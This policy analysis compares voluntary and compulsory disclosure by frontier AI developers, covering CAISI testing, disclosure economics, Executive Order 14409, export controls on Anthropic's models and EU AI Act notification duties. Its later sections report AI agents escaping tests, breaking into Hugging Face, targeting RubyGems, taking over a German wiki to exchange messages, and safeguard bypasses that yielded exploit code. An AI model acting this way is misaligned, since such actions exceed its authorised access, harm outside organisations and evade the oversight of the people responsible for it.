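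The two companies published their accounts on the same day, 12 September 2025, and both had an interest in appearing cooperative. NIST later confirmed that CAISI's work had led to concrete security improvements, although NIST was also a party to the collaboration. The companies had already dealt with nearly all the flaws they described. An exception was a universal jailbreak that the testers had recently produced with an automated system and that Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards. The accounts are good evidence that the testing found real problems, but they cannot show how many problems remained or whether a company ever rejected the testers' advice.

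### Whether a legal duty could obtain the same access

CAISI's own staff tested ChatGPT Agent and found flaws that OpenAI did not know about. BIS's proposed rule would not have uncovered these flaws because it relied on companies' own red-team results.

That is an argument for access over written reports, and a law could require access too. But a law could reproduce some kinds of help from the companies better than others. The table lists the forms of access that Anthropic and OpenAI described, with a judgment of how well a law could reproduce each.

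| What the company provided | Whether a law could require it |
|---|---|
| A model with its safeguards removed | Yes, if the law names it, though the company may have to prepare a special version |
| Safeguard designs, content rules and lists of known weaknesses | Yes for existing documents, but staff might write less down in future |
| Live scores from the system that screens conversations | Probably, if officials know that such a tool exists |
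| Unfinished safeguards | With difficulty, since the company decides when a prototype is ready to show |
| Frequent conversations with engineers | Officials can require meetings, but they cannot easily require engineers to volunteer ideas |

A legal duty seems strongest when it covers things officials can specify in advance, but the companies' cooperation with testers was often harder to predict. OpenAI built special configurations for the British testers in response to their latest findings and met them about once a week. Anthropic was in daily contact with its testers during critical phases and gave them direct access to its classifiers' scores, so they could see how close an attack had come to succeeding. A regulator could write a general duty to give reasonable assistance, but the company's lawyers would then have a say in what was reasonable.

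A company's list of known weaknesses helps CAISI focus its work, but a regulator might use the same list as evidence that the company released a product it knew was flawed. A law could reduce this risk by keeping testing separate from enforcement. It could also guarantee a minimum, such as access to every model above some size, and leave closer collaboration voluntary.

### What company staff and officials have said

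Testimony from people who have shared information with CAISI both voluntarily and under a legal order would be the best evidence on this question, but no company employee or official appears to have publicly compared the two. Anthropic and OpenAI both call their work with CAISI voluntary and praise the results, but neither claims that it would have shared less under a legal duty.

The companies compare deep access with shallow access. Anthropic reports that testers with more access found more sophisticated flaws, and OpenAI reports that ongoing work can yield more than a single evaluation before release. Both statements are credible because they rest on particular findings, but they apply equally to voluntary access and access required by law. OpenAI also has a wider interest in CAISI's success because the company wants the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems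 under a single national regime.

A dispute in Congress provides some indirect evidence on the other side. On 10 August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, who favours stricter regulation, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent security lapses. In *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), he complained that both companies had provided some but not all of the information the members wanted. The episode shows only that requests from members of Congress do not always get full answers. The companies were answering critics who might publish the reply, which is very different from helping a technical partner in confidence, and Casar himself judged whether the answers were complete.

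The Commerce Department may already have the records for a better comparison. If Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies BIS surveyed in January 2024, officials could compare each company's compulsory answers with what it disclosed under its voluntary agreement, allowing for differences in the questions.

### What the agreements leave out

The agreements concern models rather than training runs, which are the subject of much of the debate about reporting. NIST describes access to major new models and does not mention a duty to announce a run before it starts. CAISI has tested unreleased models, so its access can begin well before launch, but apparently only when the developer offers a model or CAISI knows enough to ask. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, also relies on voluntary sharing and concerns models that are nearly ready for outside partners.

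CAISI cannot block a release or compel a company to hand over a model. The agreements also do not cover the whole industry. NIST's announcements of 2024 and 2026 name five companies, but not Meta, which has trained some of the largest models by estimated computation.

A company that has cooperated for years can also withhold a model from testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, most of them by the previous model, Mythos 5. Nobody has established that the institute's report caused the refusal. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations, but Mythos 5 was under a similar restriction when the institute tested it.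 Anthropic had also paused some outside cyber evaluations while it tightened its controls.

Whatever the reason, the British testers lost pre-release access to the successor of a model that had just worried them, and they had no legal power to demand it. No similar case has come to light at CAISI in the US, but its agreements leave companies just as free to refuse.

The public has also learned less about CAISI's work over time. CAISI published evaluations of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, as recently as 1 May 2026. In June, Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about press reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and asked them to let it publish its research where possible. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

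Confidentiality does not necessarily reduce the information CAISI receives, because it can make a company more willing to cooperate. But outsiders can no longer check whether CAISI tests thoroughly, and customers cannot reward a company whose model did well.

CAISI also has little funding and has changed repeatedly. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months. The administration has since renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in October that three of its senior officials would move to the White House. In an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, some critics said political control might lead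 officials to alter or mute findings, while others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention. Companies deciding how much to share can't be sure who will read the material or who will run the agency next year.

### When staying silent pays

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), showed that buyers' suspicion of silence can force sellers to disclose even unflattering information. This is economists' standard explanation for such disclosures, and the same reasoning applies to AI developers and a government.

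Suppose the safety quality of developers' models is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it, and reporting is free. If everyone stays silent, the government assumes that each model has the average score, 50. Every developer above 50 then gains by reporting. Those still silent now have an average of 25, so the ones above 25 report as well. This continues until every developer with a score above zero has reported. The government then knows every score without having to pass a law.

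Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), added a cost of reporting. Call the cost c and measure it in points of quality, so that a cost of 10 cancels the benefit of a rating 10 points higher. Let t be the score below which developers stay silent. Their average is t/2, and the government assigns that rating to anyone who does not report. A developer with a score of exactly t is indifferent between reporting, which is worth t − c, and silence, which is worth t/2:

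t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If reporting lowers a developer's payoff by 10, developers with scores below 20, the ones officials most need to hear from, stay silent, and the government rates them at 10. A developer with a score of 25 reports because it gets 25 − 10 = 15, which is more than the 10 it would get by staying silent. A developer with a score of 15 would get only 5 by reporting, so it stays silent.

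The model assumes the government knows that a developer has a result to report. Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) examines disclosure without that assumption. A silent developer might be hiding a bad result, or it might not have a result yet, so the government cannot treat silence as harshly, and developers with poor results can hide among those with none.

The table extends the example by assuming that the government gives a developer with no results the average rating of 50. A developer that does have results stays silent if its score is below the figure shown.

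| Chance, in the government's view, that a developer has no results | Reporting is free | Reporting costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 |
| 1 in 10 | 24 | 35 |
| 1 in 2 | 41 | 52 |

Uncertainty about whether results exist can therefore undermine voluntary disclosure more than the cost of reporting does. This is a serious weakness in arrangements such as CAISI's, because a government may not know about a model that a developer trains and uses only internally. A short compulsory notice of each training run, with its expected end date, would make silence after that date more suspicious. This could encourage developers to disclose test results voluntarily, even if the law did not require them to.

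The reasoning also fails if developers cannot prove their scores, because those with the worst scores will claim good ones. Independent testing helps because CAISI can check a claim itself. Developers must also know their scores, and a company can avoid bad news by testing less. Most importantly, the government has to treat silent companies worse than those that report good scores. CAISI cannot impose a penalty, so the incentive has to come from elsewhere, such as government contracts or the fear of legislation.

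A single score also leaves out the danger that comes with greater capability. A developer that reports a powerful model may face restrictions as well as receive credit. Ticong notes that Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to selected American organisations after a US government review. Another developer might conclude that reporting an unusually capable model will delay the model's sale, however good its safeguards are.

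Separate requests from several agencies raise the cost of reporting. If three agencies each ask for a report that costs 10, the total cost is 30, and developers with scores below 60 don't report. A developer with a score of 50 would report if only one agency asked. With three, it would be left with 20 after reporting, but would get a rating of 30 if it stayed silent. With five requests, the total cost is 50, and even a developer with a perfect score gains nothing by reporting.

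These figures assume that the total reward for reporting stays the same however many agencies ask, for example because each of the three controls a third of what the company wants. If each agency offered a full reward, the company could consider each request separately, and only developers below 20 would refuse. The costs may also total less than 30. If a company can reuse its first report and spends only 2 points adapting it for each of the other two agencies, the total is 14 and the threshold is 28. Nobody has measured these costs for AI developers, so the example cannot predict how many would stay silent. When several agencies ask about the same model, the example suggests checking whether they accept the same report and whether answering another agency brings the company any further benefit.

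## Overlapping federal requests in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about sixteen months after he revoked Biden's order. The new order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI had powerful models ready before the process existed, so they had to negotiate each release with officials.

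### What the order asks of developers

The order gives instructions only to agencies. It contains no compute threshold, no duty for companies to announce a training run, and no penalty. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the military's electronic intelligence agency), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which helps defend civilian networks) in charge of the process. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

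Their first task was to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA and other defence officials. The Commerce Department is not on this shorter list, although its AI centre, CAISI, has experience testing models.

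Their second task was to design a framework that would let a developer do three things:

- ask whether a model under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- help officials choose those partners, who would use their early access to protect critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end at the release to trusted partners, which may come before the public release that news reports usually describe as the endpoint. A company that gives partners a model two weeks before the public could therefore give the government access up to 44 days before the public.

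Sharing a model is voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a company cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment. The NSA can presumably test any model that is on sale, but before a model goes on sale, the agency depends on the developer for access.

The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. This is weaker than a ban, because another section preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department already had the power to restrict exports, and used it against Anthropic ten days later.

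### The postponed signing

Officials had planned to issue the order in May. The National Cyber Director's office briefed the developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on 19 May, and Trump could have signed the order two days later, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Trump then postponed the signing ceremony because he was concerned that such a policy could weaken America's technological edge, according to an Associated Press article in Newsday.

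SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that the original draft of the executive order asked for access up to 90 days before release. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their products, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. Tech Jack Solutions relays reports that leading developers wanted 14 days, and that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's adviser David Sacks called the President before he pulled the order. The White House has not confirmed the calls.

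*White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) notes that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, so it would be an exaggeration to say that companies got the draft withdrawn. Reuters had also described the framework as voluntary before the postponement, so companies did not turn a compulsory scheme into an optional one at the last minute. The shorter review period is the only change that clearly matches their objections. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that disagreement inside the administration over how restrictive the programme should be also delayed the order for weeks.

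### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

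After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg article republished by News Times, says the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says officials had given the company only verbal evidence of the problem.

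Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious the bypass was, and no published test settles the question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. The administration accused Anthropic of "recklessness". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to Mythos's full hacking abilities.

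Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI is the part of the department that does such assessments, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a gap that worries officials.

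The Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 from 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable returned the next day, after 19 days offline. According to *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, Anthropic agreed as conditions to look for weaknesses in its own security, plan later releases with officials and report any malicious use it found. Anthropic thus made a reporting commitment because of an export dispute, without any reporting law.

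OpenAI's experience was milder. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when the National Cyber Director's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked it to limit the release. Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, also spoke to Altman. On 26 June OpenAI released it to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these companies, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government they were participating. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* found the criteria for choosing them unclear.

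CAISI then tested the model further while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a green light, but a White House official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted".

### A framework that companies had to memorise

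The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, and officials presented it to companies three days later. The White House did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) from the day of the meeting, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Various officials would carry out the review instead of a single office. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, which weakens the order's offer to discuss models under development.

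During the review, the company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, observes that earlier proposals often overlooked this kind of internal use. The restriction also gives companies a reason not to volunteer, because a developer that submits a model may lose much of its own use of it for up to 30 days, while one that doesn't can keep using its model for research.

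Accounts differ on how much companies knew beforehand. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the day of the August meeting that leading developers had not yet seen the details. Five weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting said that industry had returned edits to an earlier draft. Officials did not let anyone at the meeting scan or photograph the final text, so companies were relying largely on memory. They still did not know how to approach the government, who would review a model or which models the framework covered. One source said the definition amounted to the government telling developers that they would know when they were making a frontier model.

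### Who asked for what

The table shows the requests that the order and press reports describe.

| Government body | Request | Company | Type of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Secretary | Apply for a licence before giving foreign nationals access | Anthropic | Permission, with penalties |
| CAISI | Provide models and safeguards for testing | Anthropic and OpenAI | Test of capabilities and safeguards |
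| National Cyber Director's office and OSTP | Limit the first release to approved partners | OpenAI | Restriction on release |
| Commerce Secretary | Confirm that all relevant parts of government have tested and approved the model | OpenAI | Check on other agencies' work |
| NSA | Take part in classified tests of hacking ability | Any willing developer | Test of capabilities |
| Treasury, with the NSA and CISA | Join a clearing house for software vulnerabilities | Any willing developer, including Anthropic | Information about software flaws |

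The most likely duplication is between CAISI's and the NSA's testing, since both want to know how well a model can hack. No public document shows whether the NSA tested Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 itself or used CAISI's results. CAISI's later tests of Fable may have repeated some work from before the launch, but officials had a new bypass and a new safeguard to examine. The other requests concern different things, even when they involve the same model. There is one probable overlap and no confirmed duplicate, which is too little evidence to count the duplicate requests.

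Press reports describe poor coordination more than duplication. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* mentions negotiations with many agencies "sometimes at odds" but gives no example of two agencies asking for the same information. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026), published by the regulatory news service MLex, reports an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. The clearest evidence is Kessler's testimony that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review. He said none was required because this kind of letter, unlike a licence, does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

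Even when agencies ask different questions, their requests can be a burden if any agency can delay a release. Suppose five offices examine a model and each independently has a one in ten chance of objecting. The chance of at least one objection is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. A rule against duplicate requests would not change that figure, but a published list of what each office wanted would let the company prepare.

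### Approval with unknown criteria

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, argued in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. He cited the withdrawal of Fable and the limits on GPT-5.6. His main complaint was that nobody, including the administration, knew how to qualify for approval. He thought the administration had no clear idea which safety standards it would accept for a model as capable as Mythos.

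Ball accepts that the dangers are real. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, his economic argument is that developers recover the cost of training a model in its first few months on the market, before rivals catch up. If that period lasts 90 days, Fable spent about a fifth of it offline. He predicted that the approach would break the AI industry within three to six months, but both models were on general sale within two weeks of his essay, so his prediction went untested. He would have government-certified auditors check whether each company follows its own safety plan, instead of having officials review each model. Ball was about to join OpenAI when he wrote the essay, though he said the views were his own.

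People with different politics agree with him. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only, and Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, describing a "de facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress also concedes that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

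The government's case starts from the models' capabilities. A source told Axios that officials intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The White House maintains that testing is voluntary and that companies decide when and how to release their models. Export controls also let officials act within days, faster than Congress could have. There is also a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, since adversaries might learn from a published threshold what to aim for, and developers might train models to score just below it.

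That case is weaker for the rest of the framework, because a company could know whom to contact, how long a review takes and what counts as adequate safeguards without seeing any test questions. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports the White House's explanation that officials need not broadcast something merely because it is unclassified. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the framework.

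Ball is right about the criteria, but the evidence on compulsion differs between the two companies. Anthropic faced a legal order under export control law, with penalties, while OpenAI faced a request it could legally have refused, two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Kessler himself connected the two cases when a congressman asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward. He said companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models if they did not follow the order's voluntary path.

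### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment;
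- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all the others.

The accord creates no regulatory duty and does not require any report to government, so information goes no further than the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and Amodei called it only "a start". According to Mascellino, the companies will meet regularly to work out safety standards, and the text acknowledges that laws might eventually follow.

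The accord covers training, whereas the August framework concentrates on nearly finished models. Together, they let the government see a model shortly before release and a company's board learn what happened during training. Neither provides for notifying officials that a large run is about to begin. The audits will at least create written records that a later law could require companies to hand over.

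### Whether companies shared more

Both companies were already sharing a good deal before the export controls. Anthropic had worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards before launch, and OpenAI had begun previewing GPT-5.6 in late May. The controls therefore cannot have prompted that early access, though the prospect of the June order may have encouraged it.

Afterwards Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models and their safeguards, notify them of significant jailbreaks, send them its reports on malicious users before publication, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. Anthropic says these commitments combine existing work with new proposals, so it is hard to tell how many of them resulted from the pressure. No outsider has published a check on whether the company kept them. The commitments cover finished models and misuse,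 which were the government's concerns at the time, and do not include notice of future training runs.

Companies learned less from the pressure about what would satisfy the government. Anthropic learned the conditions for restoring its models only by negotiating, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change them. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. A source told Axios that such an agreed scale might have avoided the export controls.

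A duty to report red-team results, like the one in Biden's order, would have been less certain to help because Amazon, not Anthropic, found the bypass. The voluntary channel for outside parties that IAPS proposed in 2024 would have suited such a finding better. Officials could have received Amazon's evidence in writing, and Anthropic could have responded before anyone restricted the model.

Other developers could conclude from the summer that they should involve officials early, as OpenAI did, but that doing so offers limited protection, since Anthropic had also worked with the government before launch. However, Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time over being designated a supply-chain risk, and Ball could not tell whether the controls reflected hostility to the company or extreme caution about security. Anthropic's experience may therefore be a poor guide to how the administration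 would treat a company with which it had better relations.

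## The European Union's notification duty

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, has required developers since 2 August 2025 to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of their largest models. This applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The Commission's AI Office enforces the duty.

### Two weeks to notify

The Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and adds further duties for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. This count is cumulative, so developers must add the operations from pretraining and reinforcement learning together. BIS did not specify whether developers should do so.

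The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". *Recital 112*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends that a model will qualify.

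The cluster from the BIS example, which performs 10^20 operations a second at full use, shows what this means in practice. At 40% utilization, it reaches the European threshold after:

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 × 10^5 seconds ≈ 2.9 days

A run of 10^26 operations takes 29 days on this cluster. If the developer planned it months ahead, the notice is due months ahead too. Even if the developer counted only from when the run passed 10^25 operations, the two weeks would end around day 17, with 12 days of training left. But a developer could decide on a run of just over 10^25 operations, finish it and still have more than a week to send the notice.

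The notice can be short. It must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the threshold, which corresponds to only one of Belfield's eight items, the number of operations. Article 52 does not require the run's dates, location or security. It is also hard for an official to prove when a developer first knew how large a run would be.

### Contesting the classification

A developer can argue in its notice that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The burden of proof is on the developer, and if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands. The case is harder to prove for a company that notifies before training, as the law intends, because it has no test results yet.

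The Commission can also designate models itself, including models that nobody has notified it about and models below the threshold. The Commission says its criteria include capability tests, the number of users and access to tools. An independent scientific panel can prompt it to designate a model. Six months after such a designation, a developer can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons. This power partly answers Omaar's concern that compute thresholds miss high-performing models, but the Commission first has to learn that the model exists.

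That is difficult when a model stays inside the company. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, notes that the Act excludes models that developers use for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer that plans to sell a model should therefore notify early, but one that plans to keep it for its own use can argue that it owes no notice. Anthropic may be able to make this argument about its unreleased November model.

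### From notice to documents and fines

Most of the information the Commission can obtain comes after the notice. All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy, as Steptoe explains. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test the models, protect them against theft, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the Commission gave examples of systemic risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control.

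| Part of the Act | What the Commission receives | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 52 | Evidence that a model meets the threshold | Within two weeks |
| Article 53 | Technical documentation | When it asks |
| Article 55 | Reports on serious incidents and possible remedies | "Without undue delay" |
| Article 91 | Other information it needs to check compliance | When it asks |
| Article 92 | Access to a model for evaluation | When it decides to evaluate |

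The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), it could use its powers to demand information, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines from 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a company can be fined for supplying incomplete information. In extreme cases, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market.

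The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law adopted in 2026, did not change this timetable. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain uses in recruitment and credit scoring, until December 2027 or August 2028. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 shows no change to Article 52.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties. Mätzler calls the office's earlier approach "very cooperative". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies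 prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release.

Virkkunen added that some developers had not received this request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The Commission thus used compulsion partly where voluntary contact had fallen short. A company that ignores a first request can receive a second, and only then risks a fine for not replying.

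### A voluntary code inside a mandatory law

The Act states its duties in general terms. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to spell them out in more detail, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk.

The law still applies to companies that refuse to sign the Code. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies, while a company that has not signed must show that its own methods are adequate. The Commission has warned that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, since it knows less about how they comply.

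The Commission's first list of signatories to the Code, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in another way that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

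Signing the Code changes what a company sends and when. The Act requires risk assessments but does not require companies to file them routinely. Signatories to the safety chapter promise to give the AI Office their overall safety framework, and a report on each new model by the time it goes on sale. The report explains how the company tested the model and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The notice supplies a fact, and the Code adds the other two kinds of information a government might want, test results and judgments.

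The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first incident report. Signatories have two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach, and fifteen days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The first report may be incomplete. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission also said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should reduce the incentive to hand everything to lawyers first. This assurance is weaker than the safe harbour Kolt and colleagues proposed, because officials can still use what they learn to investigate the company.

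No published comparison shows whether signatories tell the AI Office more than Meta does, and the Commission keeps the model reports confidential. A company that already documents its risks well has less to lose by signing, so better reports from signatories would not prove that the Code had improved them.

### What the Commission has received

Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. Sixteen months after the duty began, neither the list nor a count of the notices received appears to be public. Outsiders cannot tell which developers notified on time, whether any contested the classification, or whether the Commission has designated a model itself. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission would not comment when a journalist asked in September which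 versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU.

More is known about other kinds of disclosure. Euractiv found that many developers published only thin summaries of their training data during the first year, and some published none. They had a legal duty to publish but faced no prospect of a fine, so the result is better evidence of how developers respond to unenforced rules than of how they respond to compulsion. Nobody appears to have published a comparison showing whether the summaries improved after August 2026.

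The incident reports show that the wording of a reporting duty matters. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It reported this to the AI Office. But according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, OpenAI filed no formal report on a May incident in which its agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers revealed that incident and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the allegation.

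The Act does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a developer has to report it. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious" narrowly. That would fit the concern that mandatory reporting leads companies to disclose only what the law requires. Another possibility is that OpenAI did not know what its agents had done.

Accounts conflict over whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the Commission confirmed receiving a report on it. Eleven days after the Commission's statement, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. In The Brussels Times' earlier *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier acknowledged an incident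 report from OpenAI but did not specify its subject, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report. Regnier also told companies that such reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about remedies.

The closest thing to a comparison between voluntary and compulsory disclosure came in the autumn, after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It then asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

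This is evidence that voluntary disclosure left out things a regulator wanted. It is still unknown whether compelling disclosure obtained them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was assessing the replies in early December, while preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing, given its exclusion for research. Officials could reply that a developer must also assess the risks of its internal work.

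### One recipient for 27 countries

Because the AI Office handles the duties on models, a company sends one notice instead of 27, and a single body interprets the threshold. The arrangement also avoids the delays in national supervision, which covers most other parts of the Act. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight countries had told the Commission which office would serve as their single contact point.

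As the single recipient of notifications, the AI Office still has to be able to check them. It has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. An open letter described by Uuk warns that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool that could expose some false declarations. IAPS proposed a similar channel to BIS.

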